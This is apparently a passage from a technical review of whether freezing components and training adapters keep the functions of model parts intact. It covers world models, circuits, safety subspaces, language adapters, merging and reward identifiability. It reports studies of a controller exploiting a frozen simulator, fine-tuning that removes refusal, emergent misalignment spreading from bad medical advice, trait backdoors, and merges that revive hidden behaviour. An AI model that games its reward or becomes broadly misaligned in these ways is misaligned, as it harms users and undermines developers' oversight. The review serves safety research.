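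On a data set with 100 picture categories and 892 concepts, random guessing would score 1%. A model with hard concepts, which passes on only yes-or-no values, scored 1.0%. Park's own design does the same but accounts for which concepts tend to occur together, and it also scored 1.0%. A third design, which models correlations between the concepts' scores, scored 5.0%. A label-free model, which gets its concept labels from another AI system instead of from people, scored 65.3%, about the same as it did with the real concepts.

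When the models had learned from unshuffled labels, supplying every true concept raised the hard model's accuracy from 62.0% to 75.1% but sharply lowered the label-free model's, because its label part had learned to use fine differences in the concept values that the corrections erased.

The label-free model is the one that learns in stages. Its developers take a frozen image encoder, train a concept layer on top, and then fit the label part to that layer's continuous outputs. The hard model and Park's design train the concept and label parts together. In this comparison, then, the staged model leaked badly and the jointly trained ones hardly at all, so what the connection could carry mattered more than the order of training. (The shuffled test doesn't prove that a jointly trained hard model never leaks. With a weak enough concept loss, it could learn to give wrong yes-or-no answers that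 encode the label.)

Few staged systems have connections as narrow as a list of yes-or-no answers. Adapters in a language model work with thousands of continuous numbers at every layer, and a later component can learn to depend on any of them, as with the unlabelled number in the $(2x, x)$ example. Rounding these numbers to yes or no would probably ruin the system's performance. Developers can still choose which outputs to connect and penalise variation they can't account for.

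## Whether a frozen component keeps doing its original job

A frozen component always computes the same function, but training other parts of the system can change the inputs it receives and how later parts use its output. For example, a planner could learn to seek low scores from a frozen goal component.

### One function, several jobs

Suppose a system computes $y = g(f(e(x)))$ and only $f$ is frozen. Let $f$ be a single unit that outputs its input $h$ if $h$ is positive and zero otherwise. In the original system, $h$ lies between −5 and 5 and is positive when the road bends left, so the unit signals left bends. If later training makes $e$ add 10 to $h$, the unit outputs every value it receives unchanged and no longer detects anything in particular. If $e$ subtracts 10, the unit always outputs zero. If $e$ reverses the sign of $h$, the unit signals right bends.

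Freezing $e$ as well rules out all of these changes, but $g$ can still change how it uses the output. Suppose $g$ begins by multiplying its inputs $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the frozen component's score is input number $j$. The score then contributes $h_j w_j$, where $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$. A LoRA adapter can add the matrix $-2\,w_j u_j^\top$, where $u_j$ is a vector with a 1 in position $j$ and zeros elsewhere:

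$$(W - 2\,w_j u_j^\top)\,h = Wh - 2h_j w_j.$$

The score now contributes $-h_j w_j$, the opposite of before. This adapter has rank one, the lowest possible rank, so even the smallest adapter could reverse a frozen goal. It would emerge only if something in training favored it.

### How far small additions can go

Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020), in *Training BatchNorm and Only BatchNorm*, studied frozen components that had never had a job. They froze all the ordinary weights of image networks at their random starting values. They trained only the batch-normalisation settings $\gamma$ and $\beta$, which rescale and shift each feature before the nonlinear step:

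$$\gamma\,\frac{h - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the feature's mean and standard deviation over the current batch of images. In a 110-layer network, these settings made up 0.48% of the weights. Training them alone gave 69.5% accuracy on a ten-class image classification test, compared with 93.3% for training all the weights and 10% for guessing. In an 866-layer network, training only these settings gave 82%.

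The normalisation settings worked partly by turning features off, with $\gamma$ close to zero for a quarter to a half of them. Their position also mattered, because training the same number of randomly chosen weights reached only 56%. A network whose main weights are frozen can therefore still learn a lot if its normalisation layers remain trainable. But even the deepest network didn't match full training, so the frozen weights did limit what it could learn.

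Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, asked how large LoRA adapters must be to turn one network into another. Take a frozen network with $L$ layers of width $D$, and a target network of the same width with $\bar L$ layers, where $\bar L$ is no larger than $L$. Under mild assumptions, which random weights satisfy, adapters exist that make the frozen network compute exactly what the target does if their rank $R$ satisfies

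$$R \ge D\,\frac{\bar L}{L}$$

(when $\bar L$ divides $L$). With 16 neurons per layer, four frozen layers and two target layers, rank 8 is enough.

Depth helps because small changes add up across layers. In the linear case, changing each of $L$ matrices by rank $R$ can change their product by rank $RL$. For ordinary networks, the proof first raises the biases in most layers until their neurons are always on, much like adding 10 to $h$ above. Those layers then act linearly, so the adapters only have to correct the product of the layers' matrices.

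The theorem requires large adapters, which makes it less alarming. At the required rank, they have about twice as many trainable weights as the target network, so they have room for its whole function. For transformers, the corresponding result requires a rank of half the embedding size (the length of each token's vector), which gives an adapter as many weights as the matrix it modifies. The theorem also proves only that suitable adapters exist. In the experiments with 16 neurons per layer, error fell close to zero at rank 8, but those networks were tiny.

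A small adapter can still change behaviour a lot if the frozen network is already close to the target, because the rank the adapter needs depends on the difference between the two. Reversing a single score is an extreme example.

Zeng and Lee also have a result that favours freezing. If the first layer is random and frozen, then with probability 1 no setting of the later layers can exactly reproduce even a one-layer target. A layer that sets negative values to zero can give the same output for different inputs, and training the later layers can't recover the difference. A frozen component can therefore limit what the network can compute if everything has to pass through it and nothing before it can change. LoRA adapters avoid this limit because they modify the first layer too.

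### A simulator that the controller learned to exploit

The world model in Ha and Schmidhuber's car racer did its job well after training. Their second experiment used the same kind of world model differently, to simulate a task from the video game Doom in which an agent has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The predictor learned from 10,000 games of random play to forecast the next compressed frame and whether the agent was about to die. The researchers then froze the predictor and trained a controller with 1,088 weights entirely inside the predictor's simulated game.

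In early runs, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller received the predictor's internal state as input, which made such tricks easier to find. The predictor was also likely to be wrong in situations that random play had rarely reached, and training a controller to score highly can lead it into those situations.

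Ha and Schmidhuber could adjust how much randomness the simulator added to its forecasts. The scores are average survival times in steps, up to a maximum of 2,100:

| Randomness setting | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |
| Random play | – | 210 |

At the setting in the top row, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller therefore had nothing to learn from, so its result there isn't really evidence of clever exploitation. More randomness made the simulator's errors harder to exploit, and with randomness set to 1.15, the controller comfortably exceeded the 750 steps that count as solving the task.

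The predictor's job changed even though its weights were frozen. It had learned to forecast a game, but during the controller's training its forecasts of death also determined the score. In the car-racing experiment, the reward came from the actual track, so the controller gained nothing by fooling the predictor. The source of the reward may therefore matter more than whether the world model is frozen. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) retell the Doom case in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, and note that developers increasingly train agents inside learned simulators like this one.

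*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that the problem is general. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average reward a policy $\pi$ earns in the real world and $\hat J(\pi)$ what it earns in the simulator. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies for which

$$J(\pi) > J(\pi') \quad\text{but}\quad \hat J(\pi') > \hat J(\pi).$$

Suppose the agent can choose from a large enough set of policies, such as all those whose behaviour may change over time. Then every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks all policies as the real world does or the comparison is trivial because all policies score the same. The result is weaker than it looks because the two misranked policies might be almost equally good, or training might never find them. The paper also defines a relaxed version of exploitability that ignores small errors, and derives a planning horizon within which agents can avoid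 it.

Sommer and Schilling (2026) found the same kind of failure in a robotics experiment, reported in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. They trained a planner through a frozen world model. In a cube-moving task, the planner exploited the model's errors, such as predictions that a grasp would pick up the cube when it actually missed. Updating the world model on these failures raised the success rate from 66.6% to 84.8% in the hardest case.

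They also show how a frozen predictor can be good at its original job and bad at a new one. Many planners choose actions by measuring how close the predicted state is to the goal in the world model's internal code. Sommer and Schilling prove that accurate prediction doesn't make this distance meaningful, because two equally accurate models can disagree about which of two goals is closer. In one test, an agent had to go through a doorway to reach another room. With one world model and goals 100 steps away, a standard planner succeeded 13% of the time using this distance and 73% using a learned estimate of the number of steps remaining. (With a second world model, the learned estimate didn't help that planner.)

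### Circuits that move during fine-tuning

Developers who want to protect or modify one function in a language model often locate the parts that carry it, then freeze either those parts or everything else. This assumes that the function will stay where they found it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested that assumption by tracking circuits in two language models, Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B, during fine-tuning. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that is enough to reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. The components were single weight matrices in the attention heads and in the MLPs, the feedforward blocks that process each word separately.

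Their first measure, circuit distance, compares the model before and after training:

$$\mathrm{CD} = \sum_{i \to j} \big|\, I_{\text{before}}(i \to j) - I_{\text{after}}(i \to j) \,\big|.$$

$I(i \to j)$ is how much the model's output changes when researchers replace the signal from component $i$ to component $j$ with the signal produced by a different input. The sum can therefore include changes in what a frozen component contributes. The second measure, circuit stability, is the average rank correlation between circuits found using two random samples, each a fifth of the task's data. A low value means the circuit depends heavily on which examples the researchers used.

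The circuits moved in every task, even when the models trained only on questions they already answered correctly. In most tasks, attention components moved more than MLP components. On a task of continuing a repeated pattern, circuit distance was 1.65 for attention and 0.84 for MLPs (in units of $10^{-5}$). On a set of factual questions, it was 1.20 for attention and 0.41 for MLPs. One exception was a pronoun task, where MLPs moved slightly more than attention components if the model had already mastered the task. Requiring the model to preserve more of its other abilities moved the new task's circuit further, while adding training data made little difference.

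Some of the attention result may be noise, because attention circuits were less stable and would probably show a larger distance even if they hadn't moved. But noise doesn't easily explain why distances grew steadily with the number of abilities to preserve.

Chen and colleagues then used the original map to select the 800 components of Mistral-7B most important for a task, froze the others and fine-tuned. For comparison, they trained 800 randomly chosen components, with the same mix of attention and MLP parts, or trained everything. Training only the components selected from the map gave higher accuracy than training everything, but was no better than training random ones. When they varied the number of trained components across nine values from 500 to 4,000, accuracy on arithmetic was 71–76% with the map and 72–75% with random choices. The benefit apparently came from training fewer weights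 rather than from selecting the important ones.

Freezing also made the circuits move more than when the whole model could change. Chen and colleagues think the old map left out components that the task would later have used, and freezing these pushed the function elsewhere. A further test supports this explanation. They fine-tuned the model freely, mapped the resulting circuit, then started again and trained only the components on the new map. This method did substantially better on arithmetic, but it requires developers to complete the training before they know what to freeze.

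### Interference at a frozen component

Three of the same researchers later proposed a mechanism that could explain some of this. As Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training*, explain, language models represent far more features than their internal vectors have dimensions, so the directions for different features overlap. If a frozen component detects feature $i$ along direction $f_i$, its reading of the internal vector $h$ is

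$$f_i^\top h = a_i + \sum_{j \ne i} a_j\, f_i^\top f_j,$$

where each $a$ is the strength of a feature. The sum is interference from other features. Ordinary pretraining keeps it small by making the directions almost perpendicular. Fine-tuning on a narrow subject can merge directions that often occur together. If the overlap between $f_i$ and $f_j$ grows from 0.01 to 0.3, the frozen detector will report 0.3 when feature $j$ is present at strength 1 and feature $i$ is absent.

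According to this theory, freezing neurons that seem irrelevant to the new task limits the damage but can't fully prevent it, because the same weights serve many features. The researchers say this also applies to their own earlier freezing method. They instead propose a loss that penalises changes in the model's internal activity that would favour competing output tokens. It beat methods of each existing type on both new and old tasks, across three model families, and used about 1.3 times the computation of ordinary fine-tuning. The theory makes the idealised assumption that each feature has its own virtual weights, so it is better evidence that interference can happen than of how much damage it does.

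### Looking for a safety component to freeze

Freezing a model's safety behaviour would be easiest if that behaviour had its own set of weights or directions. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They compared each model's weights before and after safety training to find the directions of greatest change. They then fine-tuned the model on maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay along those directions.

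The directions made both the harmful training and the maths training more effective than random directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the maths data and removed these directions from the resulting change, harmfulness and maths ability fell together. In one Qwen model with 3 billion weights, fine-tuning on the mixture raised maths accuracy from 61% to 73% and harmfulness from 1.47 to 1.99 on a scale from 1 to 5. An intermediate filter lowered these to 65% and 1.69, so it reduced the harm mainly by undoing the learning.

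Comparing the weight changes directly gave a similar result. The changes from harmful training never overlapped most with those from safety training, although they would be expected to if both acted on a shared safety component. The models' internal activity didn't separate harmful prompts from others either, since harmful prompts sometimes overlapped more with maths prompts than with other harmful prompts.

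This is good evidence against defences that filter weight changes along these directions, but it doesn't prove that safety is inseparable. Ponkshe and colleagues took the dominant directions from each weight change, whereas Saha and colleagues found separate subspaces by training a map to identify them. The models' ordinary training also did nothing to encourage separation.

Freezing whole layers has had mixed results. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that models still stopped refusing harmful requests through changes in the unfrozen layers, though freezing helped when the training data included only a little harmful material by accident.

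### What freezing does preserve

Defenders of freezing can accept most of this and reply that freezing is meant only to preserve stored knowledge and slow change, which it does even if it doesn't fix every component's role.

If a frozen component's weights are intact and developers keep the original surrounding parts, they can restore its original function exactly. Chen and colleagues' results also suggest that knowledge tends to stay where it is. When they trained models to forget hazardous biology, freezing by the map removed slightly more of that knowledge than random freezing (73.6% against 71.6% wrong answers) and preserved slightly more of the model's other abilities (45.7% against 44.1% accuracy). For the repeated-pattern task, the map made almost no difference to forgetting. But the MLP circuits for biology moved least when nothing was frozen, so freezing can't explain their stability.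 Training everything also preserved other abilities slightly better, at 46.7% accuracy.

In the main fine-tuning experiments, models with most components frozen kept their existing abilities better than fully trained models did, but their circuits changed more. Keeping those abilities may be enough for a developer who cares only about performance, but one who froze a component to preserve its function would need to check after every later stage that the component still performs that function and that the rest of the system still uses it.

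Some components need weight updates to keep doing their original job. A world model has to predict accurately, and an agent that improves will reach situations its world model has never encountered. Sommer and Schilling's world model predicted more accurately when they updated it. Such updates give up weight confinement, so developers would have to protect the job in another way, for example by continuing to train the model on prediction and keeping the agent's reward out of its loss.

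## Whether an adapter learns its intended function and nothing else

When developers freeze a model and train an adapter, every changed weight is in the adapter, but this doesn't guarantee that the adapter's label describes what it learned. A "Quechua adapter" may add little to the system's Quechua, and an adapter trained on medical answers may change how the system answers questions about politics.

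### How MAD-X separates language from task

Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, designed their two-stage training for languages that have plain text but no labelled examples. To find the names of people and places in Quechua text, for example, developers train a task adapter on labelled English examples, on top of a frozen English adapter, and then replace the English adapter with one trained on plain Quechua text. (Another small adapter for each language adjusts the vocabulary, and developers swap that too.)

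In each layer, let $r$ be the output of the frozen feedforward block and $h$ the same output after normalisation. The language adapter computes $\ell$, and the task adapter uses $\ell$ to compute the layer's output $o$:

$$\ell = U_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D_1 h) + r, \qquad o = U_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(D_2\,\ell) + r.$$

Each $D$ compresses its input, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and each $U$ expands the result. The second equation adds $r$, not $\ell$, so the language adapter can affect later layers only through the task adapter, while the frozen base also affects them directly through $r$. A task adapter could therefore learn to rely on the base and make little use of the language adapter's output, and swapping language adapters would then change little.

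In the original tests on finding names in text, the adapters did not learn only their intended functions. With English as the source language, task adapters alone averaged 44.5 out of 100 across 16 languages, and adding language adapters raised the average to 52.3.

### Swapping and removing language adapters

In *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, Kunz and Holmström (2024) tested the swap on three harder tasks: recognising paraphrases, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and choosing the more likely cause or result of an event. They used two base models, XLM-R and mBERT, each pretrained on about 100 languages. The scores are average accuracies in percent.

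| Language adapter during testing | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Target language's adapter | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| Training language's adapter, kept | 70.2 | 64.8 |
| None, but one was present in training | 71.0 | 59.8 |
| None at any stage | 72.6 | 64.9 |

Replacing the training language's adapter with the target language's adapter improved XLM-R's results by 2.4 percentage points and worsened mBERT's by 2.1. Systems that never had a language adapter did as well as any. Kunz and Holmström suggest that much of the ability in the target language comes from the task adapter combined with the frozen base model, which can already handle most of these languages.

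The mBERT results also show that a lower score after removing a language adapter doesn't prove the adapter held knowledge of the language. Removing it after training lowered the score by 5.0 points. On English paraphrases, mBERT scored 91.3% with its English adapter, 82.7% after that adapter was removed, and 90.4% when it had never had one. The task adapter had come to depend on a language adapter that added less than one point.

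Individual results differed widely from the averages. On the sentence-inference task, swapping in the Swahili adapter raised XLM-R's accuracy from 59.0% to 65.2%, but swapping in the Arabic adapter lowered mBERT's from 62.7% to 38.7%. Target-language adapters helped XLM-R most consistently on the cause-and-result task, where the average accuracy was still only 53.8%, compared with 50% for guessing.

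Some failures may come from a poor fit between adapters rather than from a useless language adapter. *Cross-Lingual Transfer with Target Language-Ready Task Adapters* points out that a MAD-X task adapter is not combined with the target-language adapter until the system is in use. To fix this, the paper alternates between language adapters while training the task adapter, which provides the kind of link between modules that Schug and colleagues' theorem requires.

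### Later tests of the frozen base's contribution

Oji and Kunz (2025), in *How to Tune a Multilingual Encoder Model for Germanic Languages*, found no significant benefit from language adapters in German, Swedish or Icelandic. They trained the task adapters on examples in the target language, which is an easier setting than the one MAD-X was designed for. The base model had also probably already learned from the same text as the language adapters.

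A base model that doesn't know the target language is a fairer test of whether an adapter can supply that language. In *The Hidden Space of Transformer Language Adapters*, Alabi, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) trained a 24-layer model on English only, then trained adapters and new word embeddings for German, French, Hebrew and Arabic. When they decoded the model's internal state layer by layer, the most likely next words were mostly English until the last two layers. Removing the adapter from any one earlier layer usually did little harm, but removing it from either of the last two raised perplexity to over 100. They also tested and rejected the idea that the adapters worked in a separate part of the internal state that English didn't use. These language adapters were clearly necessary, but they worked by modifying the base's English processing, so they wouldn't be a self-contained store of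 German or Arabic.

Task adapters can also learn something specific to a language. Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, trained LoRA adapters on three models with 8 or 9 billion weights. For sentence inference and question answering, adapters trained in English generally worked about as well in other languages as adapters trained in those languages. For maths, in 23 of 27 combinations of model and language, an adapter trained on problems in the target language made the model worse at them than it was with no adapter. In the other four, the English adapter either performed worse than the target-language one or was separated from it in parameter space by a region of worse performance. Retraining only the early or only the middle layers of the English adapter on 500 target-language problems mostly fixed this. Language and task may therefore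 be partly separable by layer within one adapter, even when developers assign them to different adapters.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An adapter can also learn much more than developers intended. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, trained a chat model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, as expected, but it also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions unrelated to medicine. This spread from one narrow kind of harmful answer to many others is called emergent misalignment.

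It happened with adapters of rank 32 and of rank 1, and even with a single fixed vector added to the model's internal state. All of these acted on one layer out of 48. According to *Correct, Don't Delete* (2026), the team's released set-up uses Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix. Such an adapter adds

$$\Delta W z = b\,(a^\top z).$$

The adapter measures how far the input $z$ lies along one direction, $a$, and pushes the output along another, $b$, by a proportional amount. Behaviour changed across unrelated subjects even though the weight change was about as tightly confined as it could be.

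The adapters could learn the narrow function. Turner, Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside medicine, and the resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time with no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the adapter reverted to the broad solution. Mixing in good advice on other subjects worked less well. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad advice, and with enough good advice to eliminate the broad misalignment, it gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

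Controls in other experiments suggest that the content of the training data affects what an adapter learns, not just the fact of fine-tuning. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained some rank-32 adapters for Qwen2.5-32B on code with security flaws and others on safe answers to the same coding requests. The model gave misaligned answers to 3.4% of general questions with the first group of adapters and 0.1% with the second. However, one of five training runs showed no effect, so a rate from a single run is uncertain.

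### Why the broad solution wins

Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that the broad solution had a lower loss on the medical training data than the narrow one, needed smaller weights to achieve it, and degraded more slowly when they added noise. Training therefore finds the solution that is better as measured by loss, although developers want the narrow one. This is almost the reverse of Mittal and colleagues' result, where training missed a better solution that matched the intended division. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule to look for alternatives, but found no strong runs that were better aligned in general at a similar or lower loss.

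Oddly, behaving badly everywhere improves performance even when only medical questions are measured. One of the researchers suggested that this is because a narrow solution has to distinguish medical questions from others, and the loss penalizes rare mistakes heavily. Suppose the broad solution always gives the bad answer a probability of 0.90, for an average loss of $-\ln 0.90 \approx 0.11$. The narrow solution gives it 0.95 on 95 out of 100 medical questions, but misclassifies the other five as non-medical and gives it 0.01. The narrow solution's average probability is slightly higher, at 0.903, but its average loss is also higher, at about 0.28.

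A reader objected that models recognise medical questions very well and could treat doubtful cases as medical. Another replied that slight doubt is enough, for example about whether jaw pain is medical or dental, because a model that hedges assigns slightly less probability to the answer in the data. This is plausible but untested, and it doesn't explain why bad medical advice and enthusiasm for world domination share a direction. A common suggestion is that pretraining gives models a general concept of a malicious character, and that strengthening this concept is the easiest way to produce any one kind of malicious answer.

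A result about adapters in general may help to explain the spread. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) separates what an adapter adds into a part that is the same for every input and a part that varies:

$$\Delta W z(x) = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W\big(z(x) - \mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average input. Across 18 models, adapters trained on four traits kept 88% of their effect with only the constant part and 33% with only the varying part. The traits weren't bad medical advice, so the evidence is indirect, but an adapter that mostly applies a constant push will apply it to every subject.

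Making the adapter smaller doesn't necessarily reduce side effects. When Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters of different ranks on insecure code, the misalignment rate was 10.4% at rank 1, 7.4% at rank 8, 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64, compared with about 0.3% when they trained all the weights. They think a small adapter lacks the capacity to build a dedicated circuit for insecure code, so it uses a malicious character the model already has. But each rank had only one run, the rank-64 adapters also fitted the training data better, and models with 7 and 14 billion weights didn't show the pattern. More capacity doesn't always prevent misalignment either, since training all the weights on bad medical advice still produced a rate of about 22%.

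### Confining a side effect to a removable adapter

Deleting a misaligned adapter restores the original model, but it also deletes whatever useful things the adapter learned. It would be better to have the unwanted trait in one adapter and the wanted one in another. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, attempt this in stages. They train an adapter on the unwanted trait alone, freeze it, and leave it active while a second adapter trains on data that show both traits. Then they discard the first adapter and keep the second. The frozen adapter already produces the unwanted trait, so the second has less reason to learn it. (Ward and colleagues' reversed staging relied on the same idea.)

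In one test, the model trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports, translated into French. It was supposed to learn to answer in French without becoming misaligned. The frozen adapter had trained on different material, in English, but it still reduced misalignment more than inoculation prompting, an earlier method in which the model is instructed to misbehave during training and the instruction is then dropped. In another test, all the training answers were in French encoded with a cipher. The model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although that training included no unencoded French.

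The controls are good. Across nine set-ups, a random frozen adapter of the same size performed like ordinary fine-tuning, and an adapter trained on an irrelevant trait suppressed the unwanted trait significantly less than the intended adapter did. The plain version created no new backdoors (innocent-looking prompts that bring the trait back) in the three set-ups where the researchers looked for them. But it lost some of the wanted trait, and versions that kept more of that trait had some backdoors. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of the advantage over other methods is uncertain.

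Developers still have to make sure that the discarded adapter contains only the unwanted trait. In one set-up, the base model couldn't follow instructions well, so an adapter trained on flattery would have learned to follow instructions too. To prevent this, the researchers first had to train a temporary adapter for instruction-following.

### Adding adapters together

Two adapters that each work alone can fail together. Suppose a maths adapter and a coding adapter, both of rank 1, modify the same frozen matrix:

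$$(W + b_1 a_1^\top + b_2 a_2^\top)\,z = Wz + b_1(a_1^\top z) + b_2(a_2^\top z).$$

On some maths question, the base model scores the right answer 2 points below a wrong one. The maths adapter adds 3 points, which puts the right answer 1 point ahead. The coding adapter also responds to this question, because nothing in its training discouraged that, and it subtracts 2 points. With both adapters active, the right answer is 1 point behind.

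Two adapters can also combine to produce an effect that neither produces alone. Suppose a later neuron is active only when its input is positive. The base model contributes $-1$ to that input and each adapter adds 0.7, so the neuron stays off with one adapter ($-0.3$) but turns on with both (0.4). *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* (2025) proposes masks that make two adapters' outputs perpendicular within a layer. That wouldn't prevent this failure, because a later neuron can respond to both outputs. *Adapter Merging Reactivates Latent Reasoning Traces* (2026) reports a case in which merging brought back hidden behaviour, which it attributes to conflicts in the final layers.

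Careless merging adds a separate problem. As *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) explains, developers should average the products $B_1A_1$ and $B_2A_2$. Averaging the factors first gives

$$\tfrac14\big(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1\big),$$

which halves the intended changes and adds two that nobody trained.

Combining adapters can greatly reduce accuracy even when none of them is defective. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) reports the effect of merging four sound adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one after another. Accuracy fell from 70.7% to 60.3% on school maths problems and from 62.8% to 44.5% on a coding test, but hardly changed on harder maths. Including a defective adapter roughly doubled the drop in accuracy on school maths, so developers should test each adapter alone before attributing a drop to interference. Roland and colleagues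 saw a similar decline when they switched on four LoRA adapters at once.

Adding a language adapter to a task adapter can help or hurt. Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026), in *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, trained the two separately and added their weight changes to summarise news in African languages. The score rose from 2.1 to 7.5 in Amharic, where the task adapter alone was nearly useless, but fell from 18.9 to 10.6 in Yoruba. TIES, a merging rule that drops small changes and resolves conflicts of sign, raised the scores to 11.6 and 17.8. (The task-only and simple-addition scores come from one training run each.)

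Interference therefore depends partly on how developers combine adapters. TIES also kept school maths close to its original level in the four-adapter test. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) weights each adapter according to the input, giving irrelevant adapters weights near zero, and reports that destructive interference isn't a dominant effect. In *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025), averaging separately trained adapters worked about as well as joint training. But a better rule for combining adapters isn't always enough. *HiP-LoRA* (2026) still found an average change of 13.8 points after merging standard LoRA adapters with TIES. The change fell to 4.7 points when training limited how far each adapter could alter the base's most important directions.

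### Tests for an adapter's label

In a swap test, developers should compare the right adapter with the wrong one, a random one of the same size, and a system trained without adapters. An adapter should be called a Quechua adapter only if it outperforms all three on Quechua while the task stays the same, a standard that several of Kunz and Holmström's language adapters would not meet.

Removing the adapter should eliminate its intended function and leave others intact. Comparing the result with a system that never had the adapter distinguishes a loss of knowledge from the disruption of parts that had come to depend on the adapter. Developers should also try to retrain the function in the remaining system, because if the system relearns it almost immediately, it probably had most of it already.

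Neither test detects emergent misalignment unless developers also ask questions far from the training subject. They should repeat those questions with the adapter's output scaled up, because Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that a weak penalty could produce an adapter that showed misalignment only when amplified. If developers plan to train the adapter further without the penalty that made it narrow, they should also check that it stays narrow.

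Finally, developers should test the adapter in every combination they intend to use, both on each adapter's own task and on questions outside all of those tasks. Passing in one combination isn't evidence that the adapter will pass in another, and developers should test again whenever they change the merging rule or the adapters' strengths.

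## Whether results about capabilities carry over to objectives

Most of the encouraging evidence concerns knowledge. Researchers test whether knowledge is gone by deleting a component, retraining what remains, and measuring how quickly the knowledge returns. This is a poor test for goals, because a competent agent can probably learn to pursue a new goal quickly. Removing a goal also has a different effect from removing knowledge. A model that loses its knowledge of virology just knows less, but an agent that loses a goal still acts, so something else must guide its choices.

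### One choice, three explanations

Suppose an agent at a junction always goes left. It might be maximising a reward for going left, minimising a reward for going right, or following the fixed rule "go left" with no reward at all.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this ambiguity is general. They describe an agent by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy. An observer can see only the policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Let $R_\pi$ give 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. Three pairs then explain any policy:

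$$(p_g,\, R_\pi), \qquad (-p_g,\, -R_\pi), \qquad (p_\pi,\, 0).$$

The greedy planner $p_g$ takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and $-p_g$ takes the one with the lowest. The planner $p_\pi$ produces the policy $\pi$ whatever the reward is, so every reward function fits every policy under some planner. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

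The second pair is an example of the ambiguity in $y = h(g(x))$. Here the transformation $T$ reverses the sign of the reward, and the planner reverses it back.

Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that explains the behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, and each of the three pairs above adds only a little code to that, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A sensible account of a human being is probably longer, since it has to specify how strong each bias is. This last claim is a conjecture, supported by evidence such as people's disagreements about what counts as rational. Reversing both the planner and the reward in the sensible account adds almost nothing to its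 length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites. These results assume a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short, which seems fair.

Looking inside a network can help developers identify its objective. In one of the paper's examples, Alice is playing poker and decides to call. One program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from her opponent's confident behaviour and calls if it is below half, because she wants him to win. Both programs call on this hand, but anyone who reads the code can tell what Alice wants. This works only if the variable named "chance of winning" measures her chance of winning, which nobody can assume of a trained component.

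### What a fixed planner settles

Some of the goal-freezing proposals use a search, hand-written in a few lines of code, that always picks the highest-scoring option. If such an agent goes left, it must value left above right. This rules out both the perverse agent and the fixed rule.

The reward still isn't unique. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out exactly what remains undetermined, assuming unlimited data and a correctly described planner. A planner that always takes the best action reveals that left is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational planner, which takes better actions more often but not always, reveals more:

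$$\frac{P(\text{left})}{P(\text{right})} = e^{\beta\,(Q(\text{left}) - Q(\text{right}))}.$$

Here $Q$ is the total future reward the agent can expect after an action, and $\beta$ measures how reliably it picks the better action. If $\beta = 1$ and the agent goes left 73% of the time, left is worth about 1 point more than right.

Even then, two kinds of change to the reward leave behaviour in that environment the same. Potential shaping adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$, where $\Phi$ is a function of the state and $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards. The additions cancel along a route, so they don't change which policy is best. The other change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, is much more dangerous. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average.

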